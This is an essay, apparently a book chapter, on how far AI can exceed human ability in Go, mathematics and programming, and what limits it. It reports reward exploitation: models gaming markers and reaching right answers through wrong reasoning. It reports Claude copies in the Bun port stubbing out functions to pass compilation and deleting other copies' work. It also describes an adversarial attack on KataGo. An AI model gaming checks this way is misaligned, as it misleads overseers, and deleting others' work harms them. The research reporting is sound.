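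The finding is less damaging than it looks. A person who solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, and can't tell which attempt was right, is not an expert at it. Getting answers right reliably is a large part of what people mean by skill. Also, a language model gives almost every piece of text some tiny probability, so a base model could produce almost any solution given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledged this, but pointed out that their base models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts.

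Greater reliability can also give a model new abilities when a task has many steps. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. It completes the whole proof about once in 38,000 attempts, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256) is below 1 per cent. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99 per cent, the model succeeds in 37 per cent of attempts. It can then produce a proof that the base model in practice could not, even though the base model could already do every step.

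Yue and colleagues also left open whether much longer training would change the result. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported in *ProRL* that it does, and that prolonged training can uncover strategies that base models do not find even with extensive sampling. But long training is hard to sustain. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run in which scores on programming problems suddenly dropped, and others in which progress stalled. The remedy was to reset part of the training process, including the reference model.

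The reference model is an earlier copy of the model being trained. Many developers penalize the model for moving too far from the reference's probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Resetting the reference lets the model move further from where it began. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that several groups got strong results without any penalty, and one found that the penalty kept the model so close to its starting point that progress stopped. Other groups kept the penalty and also did well.

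*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) helps to explain why training narrows what a model can do. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, a system trained without a KL penalty ends up using only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. A strategy with a 10 per cent chance comes up ten times as often as an equally good one with a 1 per cent chance, so it earns rewards ten times as often. But the theory does not fit all the evidence, since Yue and colleagues found that adding a small KL penalty made pass@128 much lower rather than higher.

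*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a way to avoid the narrowing. The method uses repeated sampling to find problems at or just beyond the edge of what a model can solve, adds a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. It raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in three model families. This shows that a base model's limits are not fixed, but the new ways of reasoning came from the teacher, so the method would be less useful for a system already better than every available teacher.

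AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can create new ability, since its first network played at random. It had a search that improved on the network's suggested moves and an opponent that kept getting stronger. The language models that Yue and colleagues studied had neither. The study is good evidence about the effects of fairly short training on fixed problems, in models much smaller than the best ones, but weak evidence of a permanent limit on what reinforcement learning can add.

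### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think this kind of training should replace imitation as the main source of progress. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argued that developers have used up most of the high-quality human data, and that such data cannot contain discoveries people have not yet made. They proposed that AI agents learn over long periods from the effects of their own actions.

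Silver and Sutton also wanted rewards to come from these effects, rather than from people's opinions of an action before anyone has tried it. A rater can say whether a cake recipe looks good, but a better recipe that looks odd will get a low score until somebody bakes the cake. They had the same concern about reasoning. A system that had learned to reason from people a few thousand years ago might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits, and it would have needed contact with the world to discover the error.

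"Welcome to the Era of Experience" supports its argument with AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This is a strong example for mathematics, but experience takes longer to collect in many other fields. Baking a cake takes an hour and a drug trial may take years, whereas AlphaGo Zero could finish 19 games in a second. Human data is also still useful, because a language model that begins with human knowledge solves some problems by chance, while a model that began by producing random text would practically never earn a first reward.

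### Exploited errors in the reward

Training on a reward improves whatever the reward measures, which may differ from what the developers want. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes training a model to answer questions about space and distance in videos. The researchers wanted the model to write its observations between two markers before answering. They checked for the markers, and some answers had nothing between them. When they added a reward for length, some answers became longer by repeating the empty markers, without adding any observations.

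This error was easy to find because nobody would mistake empty markers for careful observation. A mathematics reward that checks only the final number has a subtler fault, because it also strengthens bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In one group of very hard problems, a trained model answered six correctly, but Yue and colleagues found sound reasoning for only four of them. A fault like this can make a system look superhuman on the measure used in training when its actual work has improved much less.

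### Weaknesses of superhuman Go programs

In Go, the reward has no such gap, because winning is exactly what the developers want. Even so, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a serious weakness in KataGo, a program that learned mainly by self-play and is far stronger than any human. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), they trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. That program won more than 97 per cent of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

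The attacking program won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo, not by playing Go well. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounded the ring from outside. A competent amateur would see the danger, but KataGo kept rating its position as winning until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help.

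Self-play probably missed the weakness because both sides shared it. A mistake that no opponent exploits does not affect the result, so training gets no signal to correct it. Millions more games would help little if such positions rarely came up.

Elo ratings cannot represent this situation, because each player gets one number and a much higher number implies a near-certain win. KataGo beats professionals who would easily beat Pelrine, yet Pelrine beats KataGo. KataGo is still superhuman in the ordinary sense, against people who are simply trying to play good Go, but not against an opponent who has studied its faults. Someone who relied on a machine for security or military decisions would have to expect such opponents.

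KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this repair and two others. The second was to repeatedly train a new attacker and retrain KataGo against it, and the third was to use a different type of neural network. Some of the repairs worked against the original attack, but newly trained attackers could still beat all three programs in most games, usually with another version of the ring. Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to be a favourable case for repairs, since its rules never change and the programs are already much better than people on average.

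## Searching for proofs and programs

A mathematical proof is correct if every step follows from the ones before it, and nothing tried later can change that. A Go program, by contrast, can lose to a trick that never came up in its training games.

Proofs also suit machines because checking one is much easier than finding one. Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 89 × 97 works. Much of programming is similar, since a computer can run a new program on test cases and compare its output with the right answers. A system can produce thousands of useless candidates and still succeed if it also produces a good one and the check picks it out.

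Sotala suggested in 2017 that machines might become superhuman at mathematics if someone combined automated theorem provers with learned intuition. A theorem prover applies the rules of logic exactly, but it can spend most of its time on steps that a mathematician would ignore. If a proof needs ten steps and each has 50 options, there are 50¹⁰ possible sequences, or nearly 100 quadrillion. If a neural network can narrow each choice to three options, including the right one, only 3¹⁰ sequences remain, or 59,049.

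### How AlphaProof finds a proof

DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, combines logic and learned intuition in this way. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and proving them step by step. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks the logic for gaps. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to affect them all. Lean users also share a large library of proven theorems, Mathlib, so they don't have to start from the axioms.

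Suppose someone wants to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n from 0 upwards. They write the statement in Lean, which displays it as a goal. The first step might be induction, which replaces the goal with two others. One is to show that the claim is true for 0, which takes a simple calculation. The other is to show that if the claim is true for some n, it is also true for n + 1. The next step rewrites (n + 1)² + (n + 1) as (n² + n) + 2(n + 1). The first part is even by assumption and the second is a multiple of 2, so one more step finishes the proof. If they had written 2n + 1 instead of 2(n + 1), Lean would have rejected the step.

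AlphaProof's neural network does much the same two jobs as AlphaGo Zero's. It suggests promising steps and estimates how far the remaining goals are from a proof. A search tries the suggestions, and Lean checks whether each step is valid and returns the goals that are left. Unlike a move in Go, a step can split one goal into two, as induction does. The proof then needs both, so progress on one doesn't help if the other can't be proved.

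To provide enough practice, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Some of the translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the system can try to prove or disprove. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, training made the network more likely to choose the steps in it, and the network could then prove harder statements. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants of each one, such as simpler cases, and trained on those before it found a solution.

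At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which was impressive but not superhuman, as it was one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean for them, and the systems took up to three days on a single problem, while contestants had nine hours for all six.

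Lean checks only the exact statement it receives, which may not be the one people meant. For example, Lean's counting numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A theorem about a − b may therefore be true in Lean for a reason unrelated to the original problem. Somebody who understands both Lean and the mathematics has to compare the Lean statement with the original problem.

### Spending more computation on one problem

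General language models can also write in Lean, but they do much of their reasoning in ordinary language. They can use test-time compute in several ways, and most systems combine them. The simplest is to write a longer chain of reasoning. A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a longer chain allows more calculation in total. The model can also use the text to record intermediate results, test special cases and go back when it finds a contradiction.

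A system can also make many separate attempts, so that even an unreliable model has a good chance of being right at least once. This helps only if the system can identify which attempt was right, as it can with a proof checker. Without a checker, developers may take the most common answer, which fails if the model usually makes the same mistake.

Even a fairly good check can accept too many wrong answers when right answers are rare. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which ten are correct, and the tests accept all ten correct programs and 1 per cent of the faulty ones. About twenty programs pass, and only about half of them are correct.

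Revision is often more efficient than starting again. Suppose a proof depends on ten smaller results, or lemmas, and a model has a 50 per cent chance of proving each one on each attempt. If it starts again after any failure, it will prove all ten only about once in 1,024 tries. If it keeps each lemma the checker accepts and works on the rest, it needs an average of 20 attempts at single lemmas.

Developers can extend this method to many agents that share partial results. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided agents into groups, encouraged them to explore different approaches, and then used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. The work produced about 130 billion tokens, enough text for roughly a million books.

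### Programming contests

Competitive programming allows a clear comparison between AI and the best human programmers. The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan have two divisions. In the heuristic division, contestants write a program to score as high as possible on an open-ended task, much as a delivery company looks for shorter routes. In the algorithm division, each problem has an exact solution, and the difficulty is finding a method that computes it quickly enough.

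In July 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Finals after ten hours. He scored about 9.5 per cent higher than OpenAI's system, which came second. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reported that the system worked without human help and that Dębiak overtook it at the last moment. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the algorithm division.

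A year later, OpenAI's system won both divisions. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem they thought would suit people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, though he said this was hard to predict.

In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports scores of 8,300 for OpenAI and 4,300 for the best person. The system had no internet access and used a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small harness to increase its test-time compute. It solved three problems fairly quickly but needed about three hours for the fourth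 and longer for the last. Its developers had seen it solve whole sets of earlier AtCoder problems in under an hour, so the extra time seems to have mattered.

OpenAI sponsored the event in both years. AtCoder's problems have clear scoring rules, so sponsorship is unlikely to explain such a wide margin, but a company has more reason to sponsor a contest when it expects to do well. The result meets the ordinary definition of superhuman, because the system beat many of the world's best individuals at the same problems in the same time. It is weaker evidence of ability in everyday software work, where customers may not know exactly what they want and no set of tests covers everything that could go wrong.

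### Problems with known answers and open problems

AI systems have improved quickly at difficult mathematics problems with known answers. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, includes such problems, and those in its hardest group, Tier 4, resemble research. The best system solved about 5 per cent of Tier 4 in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set. Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so some early failures may have been correct answers marked wrong. But if Tier 4 had a similar share of errors, most of its problems were sound, and the corrections cannot explain most of the rise.

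AI's results on open problems are much less consistent. Epoch also collected 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved two of them, or 3 per cent. Unlike problems with known answers, open problems may require methods that nobody has invented. AI might have solved more of the Erdős problems with a larger budget, so this result shows only what it could do with the budget it had.

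A problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts.

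By August 2026 the claims were much stronger. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included solutions to two Erdős problems. OpenAI said its model had produced the mathematical arguments, while people helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quoted the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. That is about $200 each, less than a mathematician earns in a day in many countries, though the estimate seems to leave out problems on which the model failed.

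Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. If the experts are right, the model may still have completed the proofs, but other researchers had already done more of the work than OpenAI's announcement implied.

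### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a blowup or singularity. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with a density of 1, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any outside force, such as stirring. The first term is the change in velocity at a fixed point, and the second is the effect of the fluid carrying its own motion along. Two of the official problem's four versions ask for a proof that smooth flows always stay smooth. The other two ask for a blowup and allow a smooth outside force, and OpenAI claims to have proved both.

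The force makes the problem look easier than it is. A mathematician could choose any flow that blows up and use the equation to calculate the force f that would produce it, but normally f would become infinite too, which isn't allowed. For f to stay smooth, the other terms have to become enormous but cancel almost exactly. A much simpler equation, du/dt = u² + f, shows how this can happen. If u = 1/(1 − t), the speed u becomes infinite at t = 1, but du/dt and u² both equal 1/(1 − t)², so they cancel and f is zero. In the full equation, the cancellation has to work at every point in space and account for viscosity, which tends to smooth the flow out.

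Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to build a blowup from an infinite series of layers, each a smooth flow, but the combined force was not smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on their work and solved this last problem. Most researchers had been looking for blowups with computer simulations, while Martínez-Zoroa had worked out his approach without computers in his 2021 doctoral thesis.

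Nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The Navier–Stokes proof took the 10,000 agents 88 hours, or up to 176 times as many agent-hours. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computation cost several million dollars. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version of the proof.

The dispute over credit also affects what the result shows about the system's ability. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using AI, including OpenAI's models, on closely related problems. OpenAI started its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours of their progress. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that Buckmaster asked whether private material the two mathematicians had kept in Codex could have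 played a role. A system that had learned even the outline of their approach would have had an easier task.

OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's unpublished work. At first it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had shown that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. The published proofs differ considerably, which counts against copying. But no outsider has confirmed the investigation's finding, and OpenAI had learned from the rumour itself that a solution might be within reach.

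On 11 September the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said the problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be unhurried. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years. In October a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen showed that OpenAI's Lean code did not correspond to its written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, though Hansen thought the code contained a valid solution. OpenAI suggested that its models might have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check supports the theorem but not the written proof that mathematicians are trying to read.

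### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took computing power equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive version of OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI published about one group of results for every 11 problems, but this is not a success rate, because a group can answer several problems and OpenAI left out results it considered minor.

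Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A company representative said that about half the results had been published without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The small number of withdrawals, three out of 722 papers, reflects only the errors that people found in the first day. About 300 results have a Lean version, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, and people have to check the rest by reading the arguments.

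They can be very hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found a solution to one of his favourite problems in the collection, and said he would have thrown the paper away if he had received it as a journal editor. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already signed an open letter warning that the companies' race to solve problems threatened the purpose of the subject.

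Automatic translation into Lean could relieve some of the burden. Anthropic used dozens of Claude agents to write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had a five-year grant for the same job, ran the standard checks on the 13 million lines of code himself. He said we had learned nothing about mathematics from it, since people had known the theorem was true for decades. The project does suggest that companies could check many more of their own results before publishing them, although a Lean version cannot make an obscure argument easy to follow.

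### What had been verified by December 2026

The strongest verification was of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Claude and released on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. The hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how far the number of primes below any given value can stray from its estimate.

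The Lean community checked four things. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly the one in Mathlib, not a similar but easier one. Several proof checkers also accepted a copy of the proof, which had been exported so that hidden code in the original files could not interfere. Some of these checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false result. These checks are far stronger evidence than a company's announcement, although nobody has read the whole proof.

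Other results have weaker support. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Proving this is the first half of another Millennium Prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that a committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. The committee published the code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which it did not claim to understand fully.

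Buckmaster and Alpöge also posted a paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blowup without any outside force. One step depends on a numerical data file they had not released, so outsiders could not yet fully check it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

### Solving problems, building theories and choosing questions

The evidence that AI can solve problems people have posed is now very strong. The Riemann hypothesis had gone unsolved for 167 years, and Lean's checkers leave little room for doubt about the proof. But Alpöge and Claude achieved it together. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, as he put it in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The OpenAI agents that worked on Navier–Stokes had less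 mathematical guidance, though people still chose which versions of the problem to give them.

There is less evidence that AI can build a theory, a set of ideas that explains why many results are true and helps people find new ones. The Yang–Mills proof extended methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, much as the Navier–Stokes proof extended those of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official Yang–Mills problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except that it was very complicated. He believed ten people like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s. On this view, the machine's advantage was how much difficult work it could do, not a new idea. Witten thinks the second half of the problem is much further off because there is no comparable work to build on.

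The Riemann proof might contain a new theory that nobody has recognised yet. Mathematicians had hoped that a proof would explain why the hypothesis is true and give them tools for other problems. Alpöge admits that he is not yet expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and he expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin. If people or machines can extract general ideas from the code, the case that AI can build theories will be much stronger.

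People chose almost all the famous problems in these tests, often decades before AI could attempt them. Systems do choose smaller questions along the way. The agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them, so they rarely pursued one that turned out to be useless. But they were formalising a theorem with a known proof, which was a good guide to what they would need. When OpenAI's agents solved the problem about fluids without viscosity, the company's researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target and moved agents to it from other problems. A better test would let a system propose its own problems and see whether mathematicians found the answers useful in their later work.

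## Speed, memory and copying

The OpenAI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem did about 110 years of continuous work in four days. People could not have done this because they read slowly, need sleep and take decades to train. Software avoids these limits even if its judgment is no better than a person's, although it has drawbacks of its own.

### Physical limits on brains and computers

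Sotala listed five constraints on human intelligence that have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be. He took them from Douglas Fox's article "The Limits of Intelligence" (*Scientific American*, 2011).

| Constraint | In brains | In computers |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal | A system can fill a building |
| Energy | The brain is 2 per cent of body weight but uses 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest | Power stations can supply far more, at a price |
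| Signal speed | Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second at best | Signals travel at a large fraction of the speed of light |
| Wiring | Connections take up a growing share of larger brains | Moving data takes time and power |
| Noise | Very thin nerve fibres fire by accident | Errors are rare, and software can correct many of them |

In brains, these constraints make one another worse. Signals in a bigger brain have further to travel along axons, the fibres that connect neurons. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster. Thick axons also take up space that could hold more neurons. Primates partly avoid the problem because their neurons are hardly any larger in species with bigger brains. A rodent would need a brain of about 45 kilograms to have as many neurons as a person.

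Neurons cannot shrink much further. They produce signals with ion channels, protein valves that heat can knock open or shut at random. An axon needs many channels so that one moving at random doesn't disrupt its signals. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

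Scientific American reported in 2011 that transistors, the switches in computer chips, would face a similar problem at about 10 nanometres. Chip makers have since fitted many more transistors onto each chip by changing the transistors' shape. Evolution cannot redesign neurons so freely, because it has to modify parts that animals already have.

Computers that run large language models use much more power than the human brain. The brain uses about 20 of the roughly 100 watts that a person uses at rest. Many of the chips in these computers use 700 watts or more each, and a large model needs several.

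Wiring also still limits speed, mainly through memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data. To produce each token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory. If a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each, and its chips can fetch 5 trillion bytes a second, it can write at most 50 tokens a second in any one conversation, however fast the chips calculate. But the chips can use each batch of weights for a hundred conversations before fetching the next, and so produce up to 5,000 tokens a second in total. This is why running many copies of a model is usually much cheaper than making one copy faster.

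### Fast output and finished work

Marc Brysbaert's *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019) combined 190 studies and found that adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. The volunteers in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, by Vivek Dhakal and colleagues (2018), typed an average of about 52 words a minute. A model that produces 50 tokens a second writes more than 2,000 words a minute. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI wrote about 500 times as fast as the debaters, though the debaters' time included thinking.

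Models read even faster than they write. A model has to produce tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it, but it can process many tokens of an existing text at once. A person takes about seven hours to read a book of 100,000 words, and a model can often read it within a minute or so.

A model that writes quickly may still take a long time to answer. If it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning first, at 50 tokens a second, the answer takes 17 minutes, and an expert who recognises the problem might answer at once. Most projects also include work that faster writing does not speed up. A rule known as Amdahl's law gives the effect:

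overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the accelerated part, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose programmers spend 40 per cent of a project writing code, and AI makes this 100 times faster. The whole project speeds up by 1 / (0.6 + 0.004), or about 1.66 times. If AI wrote the code instantly, the speedup would still be only about 1.67 times.

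Anthropic has already met this limit. Its programmers now produce code so quickly with Claude that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Other delays come from outside the computer. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* notes that faster thinking cannot show what a drug does over decades of use.

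### Weights, context and files

A language model can draw on three kinds of memory. Its weights hold what it learned in training, which covers far more subjects than any person knows. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so they contain nothing about yesterday's news or a client's accounts. The context window is the text the model can use at once, including the user's request, any documents and the model's own reasoning. In many current models it holds up to about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. A model can also use its harness to save notes in external files and read them later.

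A model's context window can hold far more than the handful of items people can keep in mind at once, but it may not work like a larger working memory. If it did, models should easily exceed the limit of about three causes that Klein found in people's mental simulations. Sotala pointed out that adding memory chips to a computer simulating a human brain would not give the simulated person a better working memory. Working memory may depend instead on how the brain's networks separate relevant from irrelevant information. In one small study of 29 people, those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory.

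Language models also have trouble separating relevant from irrelevant information. For each new token, the network gives every earlier token a score, then computes that token's share as e^score divided by the sum of e^score for all the tokens. Tokens with larger shares have more influence on what comes next. Suppose e^score is 1,000 for the one relevant token and 1 for each of the others. The relevant token gets half the total when there are 1,000 irrelevant tokens, but only about 1 per cent when there are 100,000. Real networks do many such calculations in parallel and can learn to give relevant tokens much higher scores, so longer texts don't necessarily cause mistakes.

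Ali Modarressi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *NoLiMa*. They hid one sentence in a text and asked a question that shared no important words with it. For example, the sentence might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask who has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden to connect the two. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.3 per cent of such questions correctly with short texts but only 69.7 per cent with texts of 32,000 tokens, a quarter of what its context window could hold.

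Newer models are much better at finding things in long texts. In February 2026, Anthropic reported results from a test in which a model must reproduce the reply to one of eight very similar requests hidden in a conversation of about a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent, while a model the company had released the previous autumn scored 18.5 per cent. These are the company's own figures. The task is also easier in one respect than the Dresden question, because the model only has to find and repeat a passage.

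Neither test measures how many interacting causes a model can keep track of, which is what matters for Sotala's argument about simulation. A model may find any one of a thousand facts and still fail to work out what thirty of them imply together, though it can write a program to do the calculation. Sotala noted that computer simulations already handled tens of thousands of variables in 2017. People can use such simulations too, so the model's advantage would be in building and revising them faster.

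### Porting Bun with 64 copies

A trained model is a set of files. Once the model has learned a skill, a developer can copy the files to thousands of machines, whereas each human student has to practise for years. But copying the files passes on only what the model learned in training. If one copy discovers something useful during a task, the others learn it only if they read about it or developers train the model again.

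*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes what a group of copies can do. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. It had 535,496 lines in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so had caused many leaks and crashes. Rust, another language, has a compiler (the software that turns code into a working program) that rejects many such mistakes, so Sumner decided to have Claude translate all of Bun into Rust.

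Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude saved the conclusions in a file for later copies to read. A second file listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three source files, Sumner started on all 1,448. He used about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. Typically, one copy wrote or repaired some code, two others looked for faults, and another fixed them. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong.

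The first translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. "Absolutely none of it worked yet," Sumner wrote. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. The copies fixed these and worked through the failing tests until the new version passed Bun's entire test suite, 11 days after they began. Producing the first translation instantly would have saved at most two of those days.

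Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which is roughly 6,000 working hours in total. If all 64 copies had run throughout the 11 days, they would have worked for about 17,000 hours. Fewer ran for much of that time, so the real total is unknown, but a single copy may not have been much faster than an engineer at the whole job. Most of the time saved seems to have come from running many copies day and night. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

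Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, and nobody has tested his estimate for human engineers. But there is outside evidence that the translation works. The programmer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which suggests that the new Bun was already running on users' computers. The translation also introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and was still available only as a preview eight weeks after passing the tests. The 11 days therefore measure only how long it took to pass the tests.

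### When copies help

Bun suited this approach unusually well. The copies could translate most files separately, and the old program determined what the new one should do. Sumner also had about 60,000 tests, with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The tests were written in a third language, so he could run them on the new version unchanged. With a new product, someone would first have had to decide what it should do and write the tests.

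Even so, the copies interfered with one another. About two minutes into the full run, several of them used commands that set aside or deleted other copies' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the copies among four sets of files, 16 to each, because a complete set for every copy would have filled the disk. At another point, one slow search stalled the whole machine for minutes.

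The copies also shared bad habits. When Sumner asked them to make everything compile, they began replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. He told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours. One instruction can correct every copy at once, but only after somebody notices the mistake.

Extra reviewers, like extra voters in the chess example, help less if they all make the same mistakes. In one fault that got through, the copies had put a necessary action inside a check that Rust leaves out of the version it builds for users. The action was left out with the check, so the program worked for the developers but failed for users.

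*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025), tested how much the benefits of using a group of agents depend on the task. It compared single agents with several kinds of group in 180 combinations of model, task and organisation, all with the same token budgets. On financial analysis, which the agents could divide into separate questions, groups with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. The groups used some of their tokens to communicate, which left fewer for the problem itself.

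Comparing a group with a single agent on equal budgets is the right way to test whether the group uses computation more efficiently. But copies also let a company use much more computation in the same number of days, a large practical advantage that this test leaves out. A single agent would have needed months or years to produce what Sumner's copies wrote in 11 days, even if it had wasted less effort.

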